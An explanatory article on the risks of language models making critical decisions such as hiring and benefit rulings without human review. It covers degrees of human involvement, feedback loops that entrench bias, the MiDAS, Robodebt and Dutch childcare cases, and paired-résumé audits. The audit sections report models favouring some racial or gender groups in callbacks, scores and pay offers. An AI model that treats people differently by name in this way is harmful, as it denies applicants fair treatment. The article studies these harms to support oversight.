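# Risks of letting language models make critical decisions without human intervention, and how this can entrench bias and outdated norms

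## What does it mean to let a language model decide without a human check?

A decision is automated when a machine's output takes effect without a person judging the case first. Lenders, employers and public agencies have made such decisions for decades, using fixed rules and statistical scores. In the 2020s they gained a more flexible tool, the large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It can process a whole application or case file written in ordinary language and return a decision.

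A decision is critical if it strongly affects someone's income, health, liberty, safety or access to a service. Examples include rejecting a job application or stopping a disability benefit, but not recommending a film.

Language models learn from text that people wrote in the past, so they can reproduce the prejudices and outdated rules in it. If their decisions take effect without a human check, those decisions may become evidence for later ones, and a flaw that was easy to remove at the start may become hard to remove. The flaw can be a bias, which is a systematic difference in treatment that the purpose of the decision does not justify. It can also be in the prevailing paradigm, which is the set of unquestioned assumptions, norms or professional rules behind a decision system, such as the idea that a gap in a CV is a sign of a weak candidate.

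### How a language model comes to give verdicts

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are numbers called weights, which store what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes an immense quantity of text, and each time it predicts the next fragment wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in post-training. They use examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks favour and penalising others. A model's judgement of a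 job applicant therefore has at least two sources: what people have written about work and workers, and what a developer and its raters considered a good answer.

Developers update a model's weights during training and normally keep them fixed while the model is in use, a practice *SoftModel* (2026) describes as nearly universal. The model therefore doesn't learn from its own decisions, even after rejecting ten thousand applicants. Some researchers are trying to build models that keep updating their own weights after release, but operators have a reason to be wary. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that every test report, security review and outside sign-off applies to one exact version of the model, so changing the weights invalidates that certification. Developers usually update the model periodically instead, by fine-tuning it on newer data or connecting it to a database of recent facts.

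A system can reinforce its own past decisions even when the model's weights are fixed, because those decisions can come back through its records, its prompts or the next round of training.

### One application, step by step

When an organisation uses a model to make decisions, the model is always part of a system that also includes ordinary software. Suppose a company's graduate scheme draws 10,000 applications for 100 places. (These figures come from an example in the March 2026 *Key findings* of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.) One applicant, invented here, spent two years out of work caring for a parent.

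The process begins with a case file. Software collects the applicant's CV and written answers, and perhaps a transcript of a recorded interview. Many employers first apply what recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. These enforce fixed rules and don't assess the applicant's merits. Even at this stage, a person could check that the file is complete and that the software has copied the dates correctly.

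Next, the software inserts the file into a prompt, the written instruction that tells the model what to produce. A person writes the prompt once and it is used for all 10,000 cases, so a careless phrase can affect every one of them. For example, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) is suing in the United States over cancelled humanities grants. In 2026 it published court exhibits that include a spreadsheet for which a government official submitted 1,162 grant descriptions to ChatGPT. The prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and required a yes or no with an explanation, in under 120 characters. It did not define DEI. When a prompt leaves its central term undefined, the model's answer depends on associations it picked up in training, and a prevailing paradigm can shape the decision without anyone having chosen it. A person could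 intervene here by rewriting the criteria, which changes every case at once.

The model then generates its output, which for the applicant might be a paragraph of assessment and a mark of 66 out of 100. A second run on the same file might give a slightly different mark, since language models can produce inconsistent outputs from identical inputs. At this point, a recruiter could check the assessment against the file and disagree with it.

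Software then converts the model's answer into a decision, a step that is easy to overlook. It extracts the mark of 66, compares it with a cut-off of 70 and returns "reject". It discards the model's paragraph, along with any qualification it contained ("strong answers, but limited recent experience"). The ChatGPT prompt in the grants case built this step into the question by asking for a yes or no. When a system converts marks this way, a person could move the cut-off or send marks close to it to a human reader.

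The system then acts by sending the rejection email. This is the last chance to stop the decision before it takes effect. Afterwards, the applicant can only hope for an appeal.

Finally, the system stores a record containing the file, the mark and the word "rejected". Staff could audit these records for odd patterns, which would be too late for the rejected applicant but might help next year's applicants. The company will also never find out how she would have performed, because it only sees the performance of the 100 people it recruits. Researchers call such data selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for the people whom the system accepted or investigated.

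Few of these interventions are human checks in the strict sense, where a person with the time, information and authority to change the outcome reviews a single case. Writing the prompt and setting the cut-off do not qualify, however carefully someone does them. The ICO takes the same view of specialists who help configure a scoring tool, because their work happens long before any decision about a particular person and so cannot alter that person's result.

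### Four degrees of human involvement

Organisations often describe their safeguards with the phrase "human in the loop". According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase has roots in aviation, where the human prevents harm, in autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the action, and in machine learning, where the human's responses can become training data. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition that requires human input only "at some level" and calls it practically meaningless. The vagueness matters because rules rely on the phrase. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, for example, lists human-in-the-loop oversight among the safeguards for legal, financial and employment uses of its Claude models. These safeguards apply only where consumers see the output, not in dealings between businesses.

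*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sets out a better, causal test, which asks what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the process stops, and a switch if it carries on and the person could only have interrupted it. Applied to the graduate scheme, the test helps to separate four arrangements.

In the most demanding form of human check, the model's output is only advice, and there is no decision until a person makes one. A recruiter, for example, reads the applicant's file, treats the model's mark of 66 as one consideration among several, and makes up their own mind.

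A person may instead approve each output. If the system proposes "reject", no rejection goes out until someone approves it. The reviewer can still block the decision, but now starts from the system's answer and has to find a reason to depart from it.

Under the third arrangement, a person sees only flagged cases. For example, a recruiter might review marks between 65 and 75 while the software decides the rest. The recruiter would then review our applicant, at 66, but the decision on somebody at 61 would be fully automated, even if the company advertises human review. A veto window is similar in that the output takes effect unless somebody objects in time. Baum and Laux note that a well-known scale of automation levels places "executes if the human approves" and "executes unless the human vetoes" on neighbouring steps, as though the difference were small, when the second lets a decision take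 effect without anyone approving it.

Lastly, the model may decide every case without a person involved. Managers may still review the logs every week and adjust the system, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls being "over the loop". This kind of review scales well, but it detects harm to individuals late and changes only future decisions.

Practice seems to be moving down this list. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone said that humans are currently involved in the process itself by default, and many expected a shift towards supervision. An interviewee from the energy industry described gradually reducing human involvement as confidence in a system grows.

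The labels can mislead, though, because a formal approval step may do nothing. A recruiter who spends three minutes on each of 10,000 applications needs 500 hours, but one who spends five seconds clicking through each needs under 14. A company that bought the software to save time will not want to pay for the 500 hours, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that case-by-case approval tends to become rubber-stamping at this sort of volume.

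A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows how human review can decay. A tool sorts candidates into red, amber and green. The hiring manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager carried them out. The rejected candidates miss the human check that successful candidates get, so nobody is looking for wrongful rejections.

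The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, the wider report to which the case study belongs, draws on more than 30 employers. Most of them believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator concluded that many were probably making solely automated ones. The employers came forward voluntarily, and the ICO examined their procedures without auditing them or tracing what happened to candidates. The report is therefore good evidence that employers misdescribe their own systems, though not of how often they do so. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. That survey came from Zinc, which runs a background-checking platform, so the figure is best taken as a rough indication.

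UK law now draws a similar line. Under the rules explained in the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". When tracing bias, an output that a person merely rubber-stamps therefore counts as an automated decision. The four arrangements also can't be simply ranked by safety. Baum and Laux argue that an attentive person who is able to stop the system can protect people better than a bored one who must approve each decision, and the ICO's evidence seems to support this.

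### Error, bias and entrenchment

The applicant with the mark of 66 might have been wronged in three quite different ways, which people often conflate in public debates about automated decisions.

In one story, the software misread a date and dropped the applicant's most recent job from her file. This error may harm her seriously, but it follows no pattern, and the software will probably read the next applicant's file correctly.

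In another, the model gives everyone with a career break five points fewer than an otherwise identical applicant, although such breaks have no bearing on how well people do the job. Without the penalty, she would have scored 71 and passed. The penalty is a bias, and it repeats across cases because the same weights and prompt apply to all of them. A bias can also defeat a safeguard that would catch a smaller one. If the penalty had been ten points, she would have scored 61, outside the band that goes to a human reader, and the one person able to notice the bias would not have seen her file.

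Such a penalty could last for years simply because nobody changes the model. An outdated norm can last in the same way. If a profession revises its guidance after the model's training ends, the old guidance stays in the weights until somebody updates the model or puts the new rule in the prompt. This persistence is harmful, but one competent correction ends it.

A pattern is entrenched when it becomes harder to change because the system's own decisions sustain it. Suppose the company adds its latest recruits' files to the prompt each year as examples of good candidates. Few of these recruits have career breaks, because the penalty kept such people out. The examples now push the model further towards rejecting people with career breaks, and the company has no performance data on rejected applicants that might show that the penalty is mistaken. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions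 alter the data or behaviour on which its later decisions depend. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which contrary evidence no longer changes the pattern at all. Whether a given loop strengthens a bias, preserves it or lets it fade depends on conditions that can be stated mathematically.

One way to tell whether a bias is entrenched or merely repeated is to imagine the same system cut off from the results of its past decisions. If the career-break penalty would then be smaller or easier to remove, those decisions were keeping it in place, and the bias is entrenched. If the penalty would be just as large and just as hard to remove, the system is only repeating a bias. Researchers can find a bias with a single test, but to show that it is entrenched, they have to follow the system through several rounds of decisions, or simulate those rounds, and show that the earlier decisions affected the later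 ones.

Most of the evidence on bias and entrenchment concerns decisions that allocate jobs, benefits and money. Much less comes from medicine or the use of force. In the military case, part of the reason may be legal. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* covers one defence-surveillance system for which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, which rules out limiting the person to a supervisory role. Results from hiring should be applied to these fields with care because the feedback differs. A hospital that wrongly sends a patient home will often find out because the patient comes back, whereas an employer almost never hears what became of the people it turned away.

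## Where have machines been given the final decision, and what happened?

The best-documented cases of automated decisions going wrong predate language models. They come from public benefits, where courts and inquiries could force governments to hand over records, and they involved software that applied fixed rules or risk scores. These cases show in detail what an organisation does after it lets outputs take effect unchecked, and how long a mistake can go uncorrected, but we can't infer from them how well a language model would judge a claim.

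### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to process claims and look for fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed "logic trees", branching rules that the agency set and a contractor coded.

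MiDAS compared employers' wage reports with what claimants had told the agency. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If no reply arrived, the rules required a finding that the claimant had deliberately lied. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. It usually recorded its findings at night, then sent the notices. A claimant who did not appeal within 30 days received a demand for the overpaid benefits, interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If she didn't pay, MiDAS moved to intercept her tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of her wages.

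Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff in the court case, had stopped claiming benefits and no longer read the messages in her online account by the time the agency posted a questionnaire there. Because she hadn't answered, the agency found a year later that she had committed fraud. It billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

The agency's own arithmetic created some of the mismatches. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes one from a lawsuit. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing his job in early February. The agency divided this sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned about $724 each week, including those when he was out of work and claiming benefits.

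Other evidence never reached the software. Claimants' faxes went into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read, and some older records were lost in the move from the previous computer, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, accurately told the agency that he had quit his job, but it still accused him of fraud. The agency's own representative conceded at his hearing that he had committed none.

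Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state first reviewed about 22,000 of them, by Undark's count, and found that 93% were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* reported. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final tally in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and that claimants had not appealed, the agency reversed 85%, or roughly 34,000.

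The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. The 85% is therefore the share of fraud findings that were reversed, and the share of claimants who owed nothing was smaller.

### Did it help when staff took part?

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also reviewed a second group of fraud findings, in which the computer had identified the case but there had been "some level of staff involvement". *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) put this group at about 28,000 and reported that the agency had reversed 47.5% of the 14,454 it had re-examined so far. By August the agency had finished the review, and put the group at 22,589 cases, with 44% reversed.

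People had taken part in these cases, and the reversal rate was about half that of the fully automated group. However, the records contain several reasons to doubt that human involvement halved the errors.

Employees' involvement could be very slight. The court examined the files of five claimants. In Kristen Mendyk's file, an employee had opened the cases, but the final steps carried the label "batch", which meant the software had performed them. They took a few seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness still testified that an examiner had made the decisions. In Hyon Pak's file, an employee typed in his old handwritten answers, and the software closed the case about four hours later. Only Michelle Davison's file had employees' names beside nearly every step.

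Staff who decided cases applied the same logic trees as the software, so they too had to find fraud when a claimant failed to reply. Of the reversals in the May figures, 72% involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter. The averaging was agency policy, so an investigator who followed it would have repeated the software's mistake. The agency also did not assign cases to staff at random, so the ones it referred to investigators may have been stronger or otherwise different from the start.

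Even with a person involved in the process, more than four in ten of the fraud findings did not hold up on review. Few of these employees seem to have had the authority to depart from the rules, so the comparison can't measure what a human check would have achieved.

The agency had considered a stronger human check. A consulting company, CSG Government Solutions, advised it to have the software recommend decisions and an examiner review them. Even this plan favored the software, since an examiner who disagreed with it would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change its culture, in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive.

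### Why it took so long to stop

Appeals could have exposed the fault early, but few claimants appealed. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases, while in 62,784 others the claimant did not appeal, so only about 7% of the findings went through the process most likely to reveal a mistake. Many people never saw the notices, which went to old addresses or to online accounts they had stopped using. The state auditor found that about 90% of more than 260,000 calls to the agency in one month of 2014 went unanswered, according to Undark, which also reports that the agency had laid off hundreds of employees who used to investigate fraud. *Automated Stategraft* explains that a finding became final after 30 days, even for someone who had never received it. Rachael Kohl, the law professor who wrote the paper, has represented claimants and writes as their advocate, but the court's account of the notices supports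 her on this point.

Judges who heard the appeals noticed problems with MiDAS more than a year before the agency acted. Kester's judge blamed a "glitch" in the system in April 2014, and another judge wrote that July that it could not read the evidence. The lawyer Stephen Geskey testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules from inside the agency, but nobody had listened. His testimony appears in a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

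The errors also brought in money. The state fund that received penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Because the agency gained money from its mistakes, it had less financial reason to look for them, though nobody has shown that officials kept MiDAS running for the revenue.

The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The agency kept MiDAS but said that trained staff would investigate and decide every fraud case. John Philo, a lawyer who represented claimants, told Michigan Public (2016) that the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically. The state legislature later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified.

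Switching off the automatic findings did not cancel those already on file. A county sheriff's office rejected Carmelita Colvin for a job in 2017 because the agency had accused her of fraud in 2014 and she had an unpaid debt to the state. A judge did not dismiss the case against her until 2020. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still taking wages from some people who had missed the deadline to appeal.

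### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015, used much the same arithmetic to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The software compared the income that recipients had declared each fortnight with the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year. If the figures disagreed and the recipient did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated any excess as undeclared income.

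Suppose a worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other half and correctly declares no income. Averaging her income over the year gives A$500 a fortnight, which makes those 13 declarations look false. Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in 2023. According to its overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and the recipient now had to disprove the debt. This could mean finding payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website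 had told people to keep them for six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website. Only about 40% of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots, so it was foreseeable that averaging would settle most cases by default.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Counts of everyone affected are higher. The responsible minister cited 433,000 victims, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000.

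Unlike Michigan's officials, the Australians had a legal warning before they started. Lawyers at the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the following year did not mention averaging. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who relied on officials for information.

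Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous cases. The government still raised debts this way until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that a future tribunal publish its significant first-instance rulings and that the departments bring them to the attention of senior officials. This suggests that a person could win an appeal without the decision reaching anyone who could change the rule.

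### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the software had a narrower role. The tax office used risk profiles to choose which families to scrutinise for childcare benefit fraud, and the law and the officials who enforced it then did much of the damage. The scandal is therefore a weaker example of a machine making the final decision, but the clearest example of bias among the three. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reports that dual nationality counted as a risk factor and that the authorities accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The tax office admitted singling out some 11,000 families as dual nationals (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

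Parents had to estimate their income in advance, and a family under scrutiny could lose its entire allowance over an error as small as a mistyped date of birth, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whose debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 as fines accumulated, and whose two daughters the authorities took into care. It also reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families. That total doesn't show how many of the removals the scandal caused.

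*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice"), the Dutch House of Representatives' 2024 inquiry report, blames several institutions. Parliament had passed laws that treated mistakes as fraud and made parents responsible for the accuracy of complicated information. The administrative courts knew about the devastating results and failed to protect people. Enforcement was also expected to pay for itself through the benefits it recovered, which gave officials a reason to look for fraud "even where none existed". The risk profiles exposed some groups to this system more than others. Checking one group more closely also uncovers more of its mistakes, whether or not that group makes more mistakes than others.

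### What language models decide in 2025 and 2026

Unlike MiDAS, a language model could have read Kester's statement or a faxed letter, which is a reason to use one for such work. But if the agency had put its rule about unanswered questionnaires into the prompt, a model that followed it would have produced the same fraud findings.

Much less is still publicly known about language models making critical decisions than about MiDAS or Robodebt. In most known cases, a person has the formal power to overrule the model, but it is hard to find out how often anyone does so.

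Some of the firmest evidence comes from the US government's cost-cutting in 2025. A spreadsheet of humanities grants records both the prompt, which asked a yes-or-no question about DEI, and ChatGPT's answers. A "yes" did not cancel a grant by itself, and officials could disregard it. The answers alone don't show whether officials judged each grant themselves or simply acted on the label.

In June 2025, ProPublica described a similar tool for reviewing contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. It was written by an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. The tool gave an OpenAI model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little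 as $35,000. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable, and ProPublica found that the department had since canceled at least two dozen of them. The engineer said that people reviewed the results and that he would never advise anyone to just do what his code said. The small number of known cancellations is consistent with his account, but also with a review that had barely begun.

Benefit appeals have come closest to repeating Michigan's experiment. In 2024 Nevada's unemployment agency hired Google to build a system that drafts rulings from transcripts of appeal hearings. A human referee can change each draft, and officials promised that no ruling would go out without this review. They also hoped to cut the writing from hours to a few minutes. A referee who has just heard the claimant is much better placed to disagree with the system than a MiDAS investigator was, provided the agency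 still allows enough time to do so.

Reports on health insurance often use "AI" for several different technologies. In January 2026, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, launched a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether to authorise certain treatments. The programme's rules don't specify language models. A qualified clinician must make any decision to refuse, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save, an incentive similar to Michigan's penalty fund. Requiring a clinician's approval may not ensure careful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off batches of refusals prepared by a simple matching program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this description of its process.

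In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun as a chatbot that helped people use government services online. The decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for the virtual minister, so a person legally remained in charge. The government gave no details at the time about who would check Diella's decisions. The announcement is evidence of what the government intended, but it would take tender records to establish whether Diella had decided any tenders.

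Recruitment probably produces the most automated decisions of these fields, but the evidence rarely shows which technology made them. The ICO's findings on British employers cover several kinds of scoring tools, and the Zinc survey has the same limitation. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study could overrule the tool, but seldom looked closely enough at the rejected candidates to do so. Lawsuits against the software companies Workday and Eightfold may eventually make better records public.

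### Why organisations delegate

Volume is the most obvious reason. Robodebt's target works out to about 289,000 discrepancies per financial year, roughly 14 times as many as staff had been reviewing. Handling that many in the old way would have required far more staff. An employer with 10,000 applications for 100 places has the same problem on a smaller scale.

Cost often matters even more. Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state was cutting its spending. According to the Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency wanted software that could decide as many parts of the claims process as possible. In Australia, the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases. A human check is then difficult to add later, because it reduces the savings that justified the system. Part of the saving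 was also illusory, because officials had passed the work of establishing what recipients had earned to the recipients themselves, who had fewer records and no power to demand information from an employer.

Speed also helps the public when the decision is favourable. Someone who has just lost a job needs benefits right away, and a correct automatic approval harms nobody. Speed matters far less when the agency is accusing someone of fraud over benefits it paid years ago. MiDAS reviewed payments from as far back as 2007, so taking a few more weeks to contact the claimant would have done the agency little harm.

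Organisations also want the consistency of a fixed rule, because two officials may treat the same file differently. In Michigan, staff who hesitated to call a mistake fraud turned out to distinguish the two more accurately than the rules that replaced their judgement. The reluctance CSG found among them could nevertheless look like inconsistency, with some people escaping penalties because an official felt sorry for them. Language models are less consistent than the older systems, since the same file can produce different marks on different runs.

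Early reports of success can strengthen all these motives. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reported that state officials were still saying MiDAS saved money, streamlined the process and rooted out fraud. CSG's 2014 reports mostly praised the system's efficiency, though they also mentioned trouble with converted records. An agency can measure its processing times and payroll within weeks, but it learns about wrongful findings much more slowly, and only from people who receive the notice, understand it and manage to appeal.

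## What biases do language models bring to decisions?

Officials wrote the faulty rules behind MiDAS and Robodebt, so investigators could later read them and see what was wrong. A language model has no such list of rules. If it marks people down for a name or a career break, the cause is somewhere among billions of weights, and researchers usually have to find the effect by experiment. Most of these experiments test a model on its own, before its decisions have influenced later ones.

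### How a paired-résumé audit works

The standard experiment is the paired-résumé audit, in which researchers submit résumés that differ only in a signal such as a name and compare the results. Economists first used it to test human employers, by answering job advertisements with fictitious applications.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested whether language models treat Black and white job candidates differently. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model saw one candidate at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to a callback, meaning a first phone interview.

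In most pairs, both candidates get the same answer, so only the pairs with different answers provide evidence of bias. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate gets a yes, c is the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and N is the total number of pairs, the gap in callback rates is (b − c) / N. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

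A gap could also arise by chance. McNemar's test checks for this by calculating (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c). If names made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and the result would exceed 3.84 in only about one audit in twenty. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is about 186. For the same company's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, b was 871 and c was 904, which gives 0.6, so the audit found no sign of racial bias in that model.

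An audit that compares pairs identical except for the name can show that the name changed the answer, but not which of the name's associations mattered. Names can suggest social class as well as race. In *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a test of hiring, lending and medical triage, the class each name suggested was closely tied to the race it suggested.

A gap between two groups also doesn't show whether one gains or the other loses. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a control résumé with no name. Compared with that control, one version of Gemini scored an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had either a man's or a woman's name, while a version of Claude scored a well-qualified candidate higher. Comparing only men with women could have missed both effects, because each model moved both groups' scores in the same direction.

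Similar average scores can also hide differences in how a model judges each group. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of freelancer and project for Malt, an online marketplace that employs the researchers. Gender and ethnicity barely changed the average score, but the model weighted skills and experience differently depending on the group.

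An audit also tests only the details it varies. Swapping names would not reveal the career-break penalty in the graduate scheme, because both candidates in every pair would have the same work history.

### From white-favouring models to the reverse

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reported that language models screening resumes favored white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. The models favored white men's names over Black men's names in every test.

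The three models Wilson and Caliskan tested were embedding models, not chatbots. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. Wilson and Caliskan put names on more than 500 real résumés, compared each résumé with job descriptions from nine occupations, and selected the closest tenth for each job. They then checked whether one group appeared among the selected résumés significantly more often than the other. The 85.1% is therefore a share of these tests and doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

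The result also depended on which names the researchers used. To mirror the US population, they chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they used equally common names instead, the pattern reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding partly to how familiar a name was. Even if so, real Black applicants would still be at a disadvantage, because Black Americans' names are rarer in such text.

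Chat models showed a similar bias. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3 chose among candidates for 40 occupations. GPT-3.5 picked white women's names most often in 28 of them, and Llama 3 did so in 26.

Gao and colleagues found a different pattern in thirteen models from 2024 or later. None clearly favoured white names, and seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two more leaned the same way, but their gaps were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. The remaining four showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women.

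The table gives some of their results in percentage points. Positive gaps favour white or male names, and negative gaps favour Black or female names.

| Model | Released | Callback rate | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (unclear) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
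| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gaps of this size add up over many applicants. With 5,000 applicants in each group, GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap would mean about 106 fewer callbacks for those with Black names. The gap is proportionally larger when measured in rejections. The model approved 91% of candidates, so it rejected roughly 8% of those with white names and 10% of those with Black names, about a quarter more.

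It is less certain that the reversal marks a change between generations. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the panel, so it is the only basis for the comparison with older models. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists an audit of Claude 2.0, also from 2023, in which the model already favoured women and ethnic minorities. GPT-3.5 doesn't behave consistently either. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study of real résumés in which it was biased against men in every industry tested, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found.

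Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they compared finished models and did not vary the training. Many of the models they tested were also companies' smaller, cheaper versions, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

### Why audits of the same models disagree

A model can favour a group on one task and disadvantage it on another. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, three separate questions about the same 120 résumés: whether to hire the person, how qualified they were, and what to pay them. Women were about 14% more likely than otherwise identical men to get the job and usually scored higher on qualifications, yet most of the models offered them less money. The pay gap was under three cents on the dollar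 across all industries. The largest gap was in one model's offers for consulting jobs, where women got 89 cents for each dollar offered to men. An employer who used such a model for both hiring and pay could discriminate against men when shortlisting and against women when setting salaries.

Lukk tested whether the design of an audit could produce such contradictions. The test used FairFund-Bench, a set of 600 invented requests for help with rent, medical costs or education, modelled on real crowdfunding appeals. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among them.

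When rating, the models gave Black-named claimants 0.09 points more than white-named ones on average, with smaller advantages for Hispanic and Asian names. When ranking, the same models placed Asian-named claimants 0.07 positions behind white-named ones and showed no clear effect for Black names. Both effects are tiny, but an auditor who used only one task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

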